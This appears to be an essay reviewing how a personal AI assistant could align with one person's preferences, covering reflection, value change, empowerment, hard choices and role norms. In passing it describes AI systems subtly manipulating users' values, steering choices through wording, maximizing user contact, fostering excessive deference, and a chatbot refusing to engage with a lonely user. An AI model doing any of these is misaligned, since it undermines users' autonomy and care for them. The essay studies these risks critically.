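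In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to the whole of humanity and called it coherent extrapolated volition. As *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarizes it, a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they were wiser and less confused and had more time to deliberate. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticizes a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist discover that they share one such volition. An AI with a single principal doesn't need different people to converge, but it still has to predict where that person's thinking would lead. *Position* (2026) adds that if the idealized judges approved of a well-meant deception, an AI following them would deceive.

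The tenant is an easy case for an ideal adviser because learning about the nightclub changes only her view of how to get the quiet she wants. The only value judgement involved is that her wish for quiet should count, and she would surely agree.

Reflection is harder to handle. The man who would give a scarce kidney to the lighter drinker might change his mind after thinking of addiction as an illness, or become surer after thinking about how long the kidney has to last. Suppose he rates how much drinking should count at 5 out of 10, the first argument would lower his rating by 3 points, and the second would raise it by 3. Suppose also that once his rating reaches 2 or 8, he dismisses arguments on the other side. He then ends at 2 if he considers addiction first and at 8 if he considers the life of the kidney first, even though he has the same information and habits of thought in both cases.

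A defender can say that an ideal reasoner would not dismiss arguments. If the man gave both arguments full weight, he would end at 5 in either order. But somebody then has to decide how open to persuasion an ideal reasoner should be, and people with firm convictions may not recognize that reasoner as an improved version of themselves. Keswani and colleagues suggest aligning an AI with the preference that the user considers ideal, but this man's ideal preference depends on which argument came first. An AI could simulate his reflection in many orders and act only where the results agree. That would be honest but would leave his original question open.

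Some gaps in a person's preferences remain even with full information, so an ideal adviser who shared the values of Sartre's student would be as torn as he is. Information can also create a gap. Someone who preferred Lisbon to Barcelona because they had never heard of Gaudí may learn about his buildings and then prefer neither city to the other.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory based on preferences cannot define full information without borrowing a value judgement from elsewhere. Even a fixed set of facts can be presented in different ways. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Both descriptions are complete and true, so treating one of them as "the information" already involves a value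 judgement.

Asking people to reflect is more reliable than guessing what they would conclude if they did. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses conversations with a language model to help people work out how an AI should act, on the view that people form preferences about new situations through reflection. If that view is right, the conversation partly creates the preferences it records, and the questions people are asked matter as much as the facts they are given.

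### Preferences about how to be helped

A defender of preference matching can reply that people also have higher-order preferences, which concern their own wants or how others should respond to those wants. The traveller may want the assistant to book the cheaper city whenever the traveller has no preference between the two, and Alice may want her plans to take priority over her cravings. On this view, an assistant that seems to lack guidance has overlooked some of the person's preferences.

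This reply works in many everyday cases. A traveller who says "if in doubt, book the refundable one" has told the assistant how to choose between two cities when the traveller's preferences don't settle the choice, so the assistant doesn't have to assume that the traveller prefers either city.

It also makes sense of Alice's first instruction, which resembles Ulysses' order to his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. Some people with recurring mental illness write similar instructions in advance, telling doctors to treat them during an episode even if they refuse.

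Such an instruction needs a rule for cancelling it. Suppose Alice can cancel hers only by asking twice, 24 hours apart, and that of every 100 first requests, 80 come from cravings and 20 from real changes of mind. If she repeats 5% of the requests that come from cravings and 95% of those that come from real changes of mind, 4 cravings and 19 changes of mind lead to cancellation. The rule raises the share of cancellations that reflect a real change of mind from 20% to 83%.

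Waiting can help distinguish a craving from a change of mind, but it cannot show whether the change should count. Parfit's Russian nobleman expected his values to change for good and wanted to guard against that change. As an older man, he would easily pass Alice's 24-hour test. Waiting is also worse for some people than for others. Brenda, who converted shortly before her fatal accident, may not live long enough to ask for a priest twice, 24 hours apart.

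People do not always write good instructions, either. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment on choices between lotteries, participants wrote instructions for an AI that would later choose for them. About half conveyed their preferences better through their past choices, a quarter through their instructions, and the rest equally well through both. Past choices would be a poor guide to what Alice wants, though, because she wrote her instruction to stop choosing as she had before. Written instructions worked almost as well as past choices when they resembled AI-generated ones. An assistant might therefore help people write their instructions, but it would then be helping to write the rules it has to follow.

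Higher-order preferences can be incomplete as well. Alice's instruction does not mention her sister's wedding, where all the food is unhealthy. She may never have considered whether the rule covers celebrations, and may still be torn when the assistant asks. A further preference could settle this, such as wanting the assistant to be strict whenever a rule is unclear, but that preference won't cover every case either. Alice can end the regress by choosing a default for the cases her preferences leave open. If she hasn't chosen one, the designer's default applies, and it would be misleading to call that her preference.

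Higher-order preferences can change too. Suppose that a year later Alice, calm and well fed, is tired of having a machine police her meals. If the assistant follows her latest higher-order preference, the old rule protected her only from passing moods. If it follows the earlier one, it holds her to standards she has given up. Someone who defends following higher-order preferences now has to choose between two sincere ones, just as the assistant had to choose between two sincere requests about dinner.

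An AI may also have shaped the higher-order preference. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In some of them, users called the AI "Master", asked its permission for basic decisions and said it knew better than they did. These users expressed a clear preference about how they wanted to be helped. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose it freely. Whether an assistant should go along with such a preference seems to depend on how the person came to have it.

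### Judging a change by its process

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how a change happens rather than whether the new values are good. Ammann provisionally judges it by how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

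All three of Ammann's characters come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley keeps watching jazz videos that a recommender system suggests, and becomes obsessed. Under the test, Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Ammann considers Finley's case ambiguous because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to appreciate jazz and the platform may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

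Finley is the most relevant case for AI, and here the test requires judging how much outside pressure is too much. People who prize independence will set the limit lower than people who think that most good tastes come from family and friends. The requirement that a person can turn back also needs exceptions. New parents cannot return to their old lives halfway through, yet few people would call the change in their values illegitimate. Ammann accepts that caring about process has a drawback, since the test would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, while someone who cares more about outcomes would press it.

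Sharma and colleagues use a related test of whether a person's value judgements are authentic, meaning true to their deeper values. They imagine someone who believes that a forest matters and is deciding whether to support a project that would clear it. A conversation with an AI pressures them, without their realising it, to accept that economic needs should come first. The person knows all the facts, but the judgement is not really theirs. Someone who reached the same conclusion by weighing a good argument would pass the test.

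The transcripts rarely reveal a user's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. Severe cases of even the most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This is a strong reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that an influence was legitimate. The test also rests on the contested view that people must discover their values for themselves. Someone who takes their values from a religious tradition might think this view is wrong about where values come from.

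*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests that the more power a system has over what people want, the greater the need for disclosure, for ways to challenge and reverse its effects, and for the person's considered approval. For Finley, that might mean a feed that shows why it keeps suggesting jazz and offers a reset. These measures would help, but they would not settle exactly where legitimate influence ends.

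### Learning to want less

Deprivation can change what people want without anyone intending it. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people living with long hardship often adjust their desires to what seems possible, so satisfied desires are a poor measure of how well their lives are going. Philosophers call preferences formed in this way adaptive. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who showed no anger about their situation until a government programme led them to see it differently.

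A natural test is whether the person would still have the preference if they had had a real chance of something better. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to plan her family's meals on a small budget, always gives herself the smallest portion, and says that she is content. An assistant that simply follows her preferences will plan meals that leave her hungry. Information may change her mind if she does not know what hunger is doing to her health. But she may know, and eat least because she loves her children, or because she grew up being told that women eat last. To apply the test, the assistant has to imagine her with enough food and equal standing at home. She would differ in many ways under those conditions, and not every difference would correct a flaw in her current preferences.

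Nussbaum's solution is to list what everyone should have a real opportunity to do or be, such as being well nourished, and to give less authority to preferences to settle for less. Because the list concerns opportunities, it allows for a nun who fasts when she could eat. Few people would dispute that food belongs on the list, but they disagree more about political participation or play. It is also hard to say when adaptation is a loss. A man who can no longer walk may come to love chess as much as he loved football, and it would be insulting to treat his new preference as damage.

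An assistant that often overrode adaptive preferences would take poor people's wishes less seriously than rich people's, which would add to their deprivation. For the woman planning meals, it seems best to point out what the small portions are doing to her, show her a plan on the same budget that feeds everyone, and let her decide. This also relies on a judgement, because the assistant raises the subject only on the assumption that her hunger matters.

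### Setting limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran try to turn such ideas into constraints an engineer could use. The AI maximizes its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, but it may use only policies that respect five limits. Four concern how the AI changes the person, and the fifth requires it to preserve the person's options when it is unsure what they want. The table applies those four to the version of Alice's story in which the assistant soothes her worries about health until she is content to eat badly.

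| Constraint | What it requires | Does the soothing pass? | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values | Probably, because it ends the conflict | Which of them should give way |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret by the standards the person has at the end | Yes, because she approves | When to ask her |
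| Bounded influence | Small and slow changes compared with a baseline | Not if the limits are tight | The baseline and the limits |
| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that affect what she wants | Only if she still knows the risks | Which beliefs count, and what evidence is good enough |

The first two constraints fail to stop the manipulation, and inner coherence even favours it. Most of the protection therefore has to come from bounded influence. For that constraint, the AI measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under its policy and under the baseline, adds up the distances over all steps, and keeps the total within a budget B:

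d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T ≤ B.

Each step also has a maximum distance. This formula counts a lasting change again at every later step, so if an AI shifts someone's taste by 0.1 and the shift persists, a budget of 10 runs out after 100 steps. A tutor who gives a pupil a lifelong love of history will exceed any fixed budget if the horizon is long enough. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for education, which would avoid this problem. But that choice already assumes that the changes a good tutor brings about are acceptable.

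The formula can also miss influence because it compares averages. Suppose an AI makes a person either much more or much less religious, with equal probability. If preferences are points on a scale, the average doesn't change, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would fix this.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave the limits, the baseline and the measures of distance unspecified, and that each involves a normative choice. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's existing path includes discrimination, addiction or violence. The woman who gives herself the smallest portion is on such a path. Against that baseline, an assistant would use up its budget by encouraging her to eat properly but use none of it by leaving her hungry.

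### The values behind a preference

Edelman and colleagues think these difficulties arise partly because a preference contains so little information. A person who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether they are ambitious or afraid of disappointing their parents. Edelman and colleagues propose that AI systems represent the reasons behind preferences in a structured form, which they call a thick model of value. If someone says they want to live healthily, for example, an assistant might find out whether they care about vitality and joy in movement or about their test results.

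Knowing the reason for an instruction can settle cases that the person giving it did not foresee. If Alice wants to be healthy so that she has the energy to enjoy her family, an assistant has good grounds for letting her eat what everyone else eats at her sister's wedding. People also seem to appreciate advice based on their underlying reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants who read advice on dilemmas favoured an adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from their own. But they were judging advice, and might have felt differently about an assistant that acted on it.

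The most developed example is the moral graph. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define values by what a person pays attention to when choosing, excluding merely practical considerations. When someone picks a restaurant for a meal with a close friend, whether it allows an intimate conversation counts as a value, but whether it is open does not.

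A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should answer difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It summarized each person's values on a card listing what they attend to. GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. The researchers define a new value as wiser in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it with other concerns. When a majority judged the character wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants thought the result was fair.

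The same definition can be used to test whether a change in one person is an improvement. In another of the study's questions, a parent has a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. If the parent used to attend to whether the boy obeys, and now attends to whether he understands why the work matters, the change is a gain in wisdom provided that understanding was the point of obedience. A parent who thinks children owe their elders obedience would say that something has been lost. The graph resolves such disagreements by majority, which may be reasonable for a public chatbot, but it is odd for an assistant that serves one person to use other people's votes to decide whether that person has become wiser.

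The stories may also have influenced the votes, since the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Approval of a persuasive story is weak evidence unless people reject an equally persuasive story for the reverse transition. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. Edelman and colleagues say that how to distinguish real moral help from subtle manipulation by an AI is an open question.

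A richer description of someone's values can still leave their choice open. Klingefjord and colleagues look for a value that both sides of a conflict would consider wiser. When they find none, which happened about 4% of the time, they leave the conflict out of the graph and let the model use its discretion. An interviewer could fill in two excellent cards for Sartre's student, one about devotion to his mother and one about solidarity with people risking their lives. He would recognize himself in both, but they would not show his assistant which one he should act on.

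## Leaving the choice with the person

An assistant that understands both of the values Sartre's student is torn between could leave the decision to him. Some researchers treat leaving the choice with the person as the target itself. They think it matters that the person makes the choice, not only that the result fits preferences the person already had. An assistant can do this by asking before it acts, or by keeping options open so that the person can choose later.

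### What asking is worth

One argument for asking the person starts from ordinary preference matching. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide. The person knows how good the robot's plan is for them, but the robot is unsure. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets the utility of switching off to zero, which makes the options easy to compare.

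Suppose an assistant finds a traveller an earlier flight home. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the traveller would like the change, making it worth 10, and a 40% chance that the traveller would hate it, making it worth −10.

| The assistant's move | Traveller would like it (60%) | Traveller would hate it (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the flight | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
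| Ask | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is worth 4 more than changing the flight, because it avoids a loss of 10 that has a 40% chance of happening. In general, if U is the unknown utility of acting, asking is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0. If the assistant already knew that the traveller would like the earlier flight, asking would gain nothing.

If interrupting the traveller reduces the value of asking by more than 4, the assistant should change the flight without asking. If the traveller gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so it is the better choice only when e is below 40%.

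The assistant also decides what to propose, and Benavoli and colleagues compare several strategies for doing so. Suppose one change has a 90% chance of improving the trip by 1, another has a 50% chance of improving it by 10, and the traveller refuses any change that is not an improvement. The expected improvement is 0.9 for the first and 5 for the second, but an assistant that picks the change most likely to be accepted will propose the first. They call this strategy "corporate" because it generates many messages over time, and companies that charge by use earn more from frequent contact.

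### When the question has no answer yet

The argument changes if the traveller has a preferential gap. Suppose they have booked Barcelona and the assistant finds the cheaper flight to Lisbon. Switching loses 0.4 if the weight on cost is 0.4 and gains 0.9 if it is 0.6. The traveller accepts both weights, so asking them whether to switch would not prevent a mistake, whichever answer they gave. An assistant that gave each weight a 50% chance would value switching at 0.25 and asking at 0.45, but it would be treating the weight as a fact that the traveller knows and it doesn't.

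Here, asking prompts the traveller to form a preference, which the assistant can then act on. Goodman argues that a rational person's preferences may be unsettled until the moment of choice, and quotes the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who hold that people often construct their preferences as someone elicits them. The reason to ask is then that the new preference will be the traveller's own, which is a good reason only if the question doesn't largely determine that preference.

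An assistant's wording could easily steer the traveller's choice. One assistant might ask, "Shall I switch you to Lisbon and save you €60?" while another might ask, "Would you give up Gaudí's buildings to save €60?" Lisbon comes out ahead when the weight on cost is above about 0.46, so wording that moves the traveller from 0.45 to 0.48 changes the booking. Both numbers are within the range the traveller accepts. Slanted wording could lead a traveller with a fixed weight into an error they might later regret. But a traveller with a gap in their preferences may sincerely endorse either result, so a satisfaction survey would not detect the steering.

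An assistant could say what each city offers and lacks, and vary which city it mentions first. It could also ask in two different ways on different days and tell the traveller if the answers conflict. These precautions would help, but no wording is perfectly neutral. For example, if the assistant mentions cost and architecture but not food, it suggests that the choice is about cost and architecture.

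### Chang's plan for hard choices

In the book chapter *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should stop at hard choices and wait for a human. She argues that how the options compare never justifies settling such a choice by coin toss, though being in a hurry might. Her workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025) develops this proposal into the Parity Framework, which has three main parts.

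The first is that machines should work with judgements of value, not convenient substitutes for them. Amazon once built a recruitment system to find the best applicants, but it looked for people who resembled successful past employees. Most of those employees were men, so it marked down applications that mentioned things like a women's chess club. Under Chang's proposal, people in a position to know would instead give the machine their judgement that an applicant is productive.

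The second is that developers should build a separate algorithm for each group of choices that depend on the same values. A good philosophy lecturer needs different qualities from a good factory manager, so one hiring system should not rank candidates for both jobs.

The third is that people decide the hard cases and the machine learns from their decisions. In Chang's example, a hiring committee, acting as a single principal, must choose between Arun, who is more productive, and Bing, who is better in a team. The illustration below uses invented numbers, and a range of weights in place of the mathematics that Chang's collaborators are developing.

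| Applicant | Productivity | Teamwork | Total at weight 0.4 on productivity | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arun | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Bing | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Charlie | 8 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Delicia | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

If the committee accepts any weight on productivity from 0.4 to 0.6, the machine reports that Arun and Bing are a hard choice. Suppose the committee then commits itself to productivity. The machine makes the smallest change that puts Arun ahead, which is to drop every weight up to 0.5. Charlie and Delicia apply later. They would have been a hard choice under the original range, but Charlie wins at every remaining weight, so the machine doesn't ask the committee.

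The committee might also drift, choosing Arun without committing to anything. The machine then records the choice but keeps treating such pairs as hard. Chang insists that only a real commitment should change the weights. She thinks that even a machine that could predict the committee's commitment perfectly should not act on the prediction, because the commitment itself makes Arun the better choice.

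It is hard for a personal assistant to tell a commitment from drift, and to know how far a commitment extends. A traveller who picks Lisbon to save money may be committing to thrift for one holiday or for life, and may not know which. An assistant that narrowed the range after every answer would ask fewer and fewer questions, and one badly worded early question could determine dozens of later bookings.

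The framework also leaves less to the person than it seems to. Chang rejects preferences as the standard for alignment, since a well-informed and consistent narcissist may still prefer to look after only himself. The machine selects whichever option it rates as better, and human commitment matters only when the options are on a par. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whose value judgements the machine receives.

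*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to build simplified versions of these ideas. One is a hiring system that flags hard choices. Another is an app for personal decisions that would identify whether a choice is hard, take the user through the values at stake, and then ask for commitments that could settle it. The framing problem would apply directly to the app, because a user is likely to commit to one of the values it lists.

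### Should a machine ever settle a hard choice?

Goodman concludes that there are choices AI "cannot, and should not, resolve". He argues that settling a hard choice takes a commitment that creates a new reason, whereas a machine can only maximize an objective that someone has given it. He also applies this argument to designing AI. An employer who wants a fair hiring system must first define fairness, and one survey he cites found more than twenty-one definitions. Other researchers have proved that three common conditions for fairness generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman thinks some definitions of fairness are on a par, so a person has to commit to one before anyone can build the system.

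He is right that a machine cannot make the traveller's commitment for them. His claim that a machine should not settle the choice is convincing for Sartre's student, whose decision will shape who he becomes, but it is too strong for holidays. People often ask a friend to pick the restaurant and don't seem to lose anything important by it.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* raises a practical objection to handing choices back to the person. A self-driving car may face many hard trade-offs on a single journey, and returning each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 70 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to take over. According to the paper, similar problems are likely in automated trading, healthcare and war.

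Chang accepts that her approach may be too slow for some uses, and replies that areas full of hard choices are less suitable for AI. That reply is reasonable for prison sentences but weaker for driving, because a human driver has no time to deliberate either. The car's owner could choose between a gentler and a faster driving style before setting off. This would keep part of the decision with a person, but only for trade-offs that someone has foreseen.

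If the machine can neither ask nor pick arbitrarily, it would have to settle the choice by deliberating. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* calls this the resolution problem. To resolve a hard choice, an agent must form a preference it lacked without learning any new facts, so it has to revise its aims. Some systems already adjust their own reward models, but only under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes.

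The paper warns that a machine able to revise its objectives might revise them in ways nobody wants, and that its decisions would be harder to explain. It says that limiting the revisions would reduce the danger, though the limits would probably be hard to set. However, it also suggests that AI agents can be held accountable for hard choices only if they resolve them rather than pick at random, because a random pick breaks the link between an agent's internal state and what it does. It notes that most philosophers are sceptical about such accountability.

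There is a simpler reason not to build this ability into an assistant with one principal. If the student deliberates and joins the Free French, he has changed what he cares about, but an assistant that deliberates for him changes only its own objectives and leaves him without a preference. Tossing a coin would serve him as well and be easier to explain.

### Keeping options open

An assistant can also support a person's choices without asking about them. Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can affect which situations they reach, and Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes it as the capacity of a channel that runs from a person's actions to later states of the world. In symbols,

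empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

Here A is the person's action, S′ is the later state, and H(S′) is its entropy. H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the person's available actions.

| The traveller's position | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Can reach any of four cities | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
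| Can reach either of two cities | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Can ask for either of two cities, but gets the wrong one 10% of the time | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits |
| Has a ticket to one city that they cannot change | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

An assistant that maximizes empowerment would avoid the last ticket and fix the unreliable booking system. It could do both without knowing which city the traveller wants, or whether they have a preference.

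In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed empowerment as an alternative to guessing people's goals. Guessing fails when there are many possible goals or when the true one is not on the assistant's list. But opening a closed door for someone in a wheelchair helps whether they want to reach the kitchen or the garden. When the researchers compared their method with goal inference, they found situations in which it avoided failures caused by ambiguous or wrongly specified goals. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute in many realistic settings, so they also developed a faster substitute and used it successfully to help people operate a difficult simulated machine by remote control.

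More recent methods rely more on what the person is doing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses "effective empowerment", which counts a person's influence only over the range of useful behaviour they currently show. The assistant uses the person's current action to learn which states they may be trying to reach, and helps them reach those states rather than every possible state. It does not estimate a reward function.

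*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. The researchers train an assistant to supply text that is easy to predict and then stop, which leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. They set the stopping point by taking the longest continuation whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.6. The first three together have a probability of about 0.90, and all four about 0.54. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant writes the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer. A travel assistant built this way might fill in names and passport numbers, then stop and let the traveler choose the city.

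The method assumes that predictable steps are unimportant. That is often true of code, but it fails for the woman who always gives herself the smallest portion. Her choice is important but easy to predict, so the assistant would fill it in for her.

### What empowerment leaves out

Empowerment counts the states a person can reach, regardless of which ones matter. A choice among 100 nearly identical hotel rooms scores about 6.6 bits, while a choice between medicine and music scores 1 bit. A designer could treat all the rooms as one state, but would then be deciding which differences matter to the traveller. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) mentions a related measure called power, which measures how well someone could do under many different objectives. This avoids counting rooms, but somebody has to choose the objectives.

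People also sometimes want fewer options. Suppose Alice can have any of four dinners and asks her assistant to block the unhealthy one. Her empowerment would fall from 2 bits to about 1.6, so an assistant that maximized her empowerment over that one meal would refuse. It would also always favour refundable tickets, even for a traveller who wants to settle on Lisbon and look forward to the trip. Chang's view of commitment makes this problem more serious, since a person who commits to one career or partner deliberately gives up other possibilities.

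Looking further ahead answers part of this objection. A student who works through a problem has fewer easy ways to finish tonight but can do more next year. *HumanAgencyBench* connects learning with empowerment in this way, and one of its tests gives AI assistants a high score for guiding a student who asks not to be told the answer. But an assistant that looks ahead must weigh options now against options later. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines power over time as well as across a population. Even for one person, deciding how to weight power over time is a value judgement, like the one Ines faced when she thought about moving abroad.

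The measure also fails to detect manipulation. It takes the maximum over every way the person could act, so it doesn't depend on what they actually do. If an assistant talks the traveller into Lisbon while all four cities remain available, the score stays at 2 bits. Effective empowerment does depend on the person's behaviour, but the assistant may have steered that behaviour.

Empowerment seems more useful as a temporary safeguard than as the whole objective. While the traveller cannot yet rank Lisbon and Barcelona, a refundable booking keeps both cities available at little cost, but once they have decided, they have no reason to keep paying for flexibility.

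### What people want to hand over

Some people would rather not make every choice themselves. In the experiment reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people liked advice that drew on their values but went against their expected decision. The researchers also asked them how much they would let an AI do. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first answered a questionnaire about their values, which the researchers used to build three AI advisers for each person. One matched both the decision that the person's values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one only the reasons.

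Participants read all three advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. When choosing which adviser they would ask, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time.

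They then considered new tasks, including apologizing to someone, donating to charity and screening job applicants. This time they did not see what the advisers would say, and they could refuse all three advisers. They refused in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both used the same six tasks, while drafting used different ones.

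Participants' earlier preference for an adviser that disagreed with them also faded. Compared with the first part, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that matched them on both counts. This could mean that people welcome disagreement when they will make the decision themselves, but want agreement when an adviser will make it for them. However, participants who would let an adviser act split almost evenly between the three advisers. These participants may have found it hard to tell from the earlier replies how each adviser would behave.

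People whose competing values were closer together were more willing to accept consultation or a draft. The third of participants with the smallest differences refused consultation in 5% of choices and a draft in 16%, compared with 17% and 41% for the third with the largest. Refusals to let the AI act ranged from 33% to 45% across the groups, with no clear trend. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory, and a small difference on a questionnaire is not a preferential gap. Still, the results suggest that people who feel torn may want advice without giving up the decision.

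All of these choices were hypothetical. Even so, participants were willing to let an AI act in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that a person must settle every hard choice. An assistant could ask people in advance which decisions they want to make themselves. Some will have no settled view about that either, so the assistant will need another way to decide when to interrupt them.

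## The standards of a good assistant

A human personal assistant also has to decide when to interrupt, and few employers write down a rule for it. A good assistant relies on knowing how to do the job well. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system serving one person should meet the standards, or role norms, of its task or role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for instance, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

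The standards of a good assistant are narrower than morality as a whole. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that an AI agent should do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that engineers could implement such an abstract principle. But people who disagree about how to live can often still agree on whether someone performed a particular role well, such as a secretary handling a phone call.

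The person's preferences still matter, since an assistant that books the wrong city has done its job badly. But learning what someone prefers becomes a separate task from learning how to help them in light of it, and there can be better and worse ways to help someone who has no preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant does four things:

- It doesn't presume to know what the person wants. It is careful about carrying a preference from one part of life to another, so a traveller who always picks the cheapest flight may not want the cheapest dentist.
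- It recognizes that some choices are hard. It gives the person the information they need and stays neutral about which option is best.
- It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request. It also lets those values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or drift, without manipulating or restricting them.
- It respects other people. It might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger, and might refuse a direct request to harm others.

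They present this list as provisional, because they think society has to settle the standards collectively. They accept reward functions for tasks such as grocery shopping, travel planning and maths homework, where people can usually weigh one value against another. The traveller with a preferential gap between Lisbon and Barcelona is an exception, so even a narrow booking system may need a standard for choices its user has not settled.

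### What raters already judge

Someone can judge a knife to be good without wanting one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a goodness-of-a-kind judgement, and they think most RLHF ratings are of this type. Developers typically ask annotators how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is helpful, harmless and truthful. An annotator who hates football can still tell which of two match reports is more accurate. Such a rating is evidence about a standard, but we can infer very little from it about what the annotator wants from life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that researchers misdescribe RLHF when they say it aligns a model with human preferences.

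If this is right, developers could teach a model the standards of good assistance with methods they already have. They might ask annotators which reply helps a person think through a decision without pushing them toward a choice, rather than which reply is better. Constitutional AI already makes the standards more explicit by having a model criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles.

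The argument works well for paid annotators with guidelines, but less well for ordinary users. A user's thumbs-up may mean that a reply was accurate or that it was flattering. The person who gave the same polite greeting three very different scores was probably not applying any standard consistently. Annotators also tend to see one exchange at a time, which is enough to judge whether a reply followed instructions, but not whether an assistant has served Alice well for a year. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves expect reward models trained on such judgements to be poor guides outside the context in which people made those judgements.

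Asking what a good assistant would do also leaves the single score in place. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* points out that constitutional AI resolves trade-offs between its principles during training, using reward models that still combine them into one number. Suppose a blunt reply and a gentle one are good in such different ways that neither is better assistance. An annotator who has to pick one creates a ranking that isn't in the standard, as the traveller did with the two cities.

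### Norms from human relationships

Four general principles are not enough to define the ideal of a good assistant. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) look for further standards in human relationships, where people expect different kinds of cooperation from a friend, a boss and a shopkeeper. They distinguish four functions a relationship can serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. In a hierarchy, for example, an employer may give an employee orders, but not the other way round.

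They illustrate the idea with a user who tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it has to change the topic and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This reply is a serious failure if the chatbot's job is to screen people for mental health problems, but it may be a sensible limit if the chatbot is a maths tutor or a financial adviser. The user wants the same thing in both cases, so their preferences cannot explain the difference.

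The example also suggests a limit to what roles can justify. A human maths tutor who heard this from a pupil would not just return to algebra, because some duties apply in every job. The standards for a role can only add to the minimum that any decent helper would meet.

Norms for humans may not suit machines. A standard such as "always be there for a friend" is safe partly because no human can fully meet it. A friend who stops answering messages at midnight gives the other person a reason to sleep or to call someone else. Earp and colleagues note that AI systems don't get tired and probably have no conscious experience. An AI companion can keep talking until morning. Earp and colleagues warn of unhealthy dependence, and of unrealistic expectations that people might carry into relationships with other humans.

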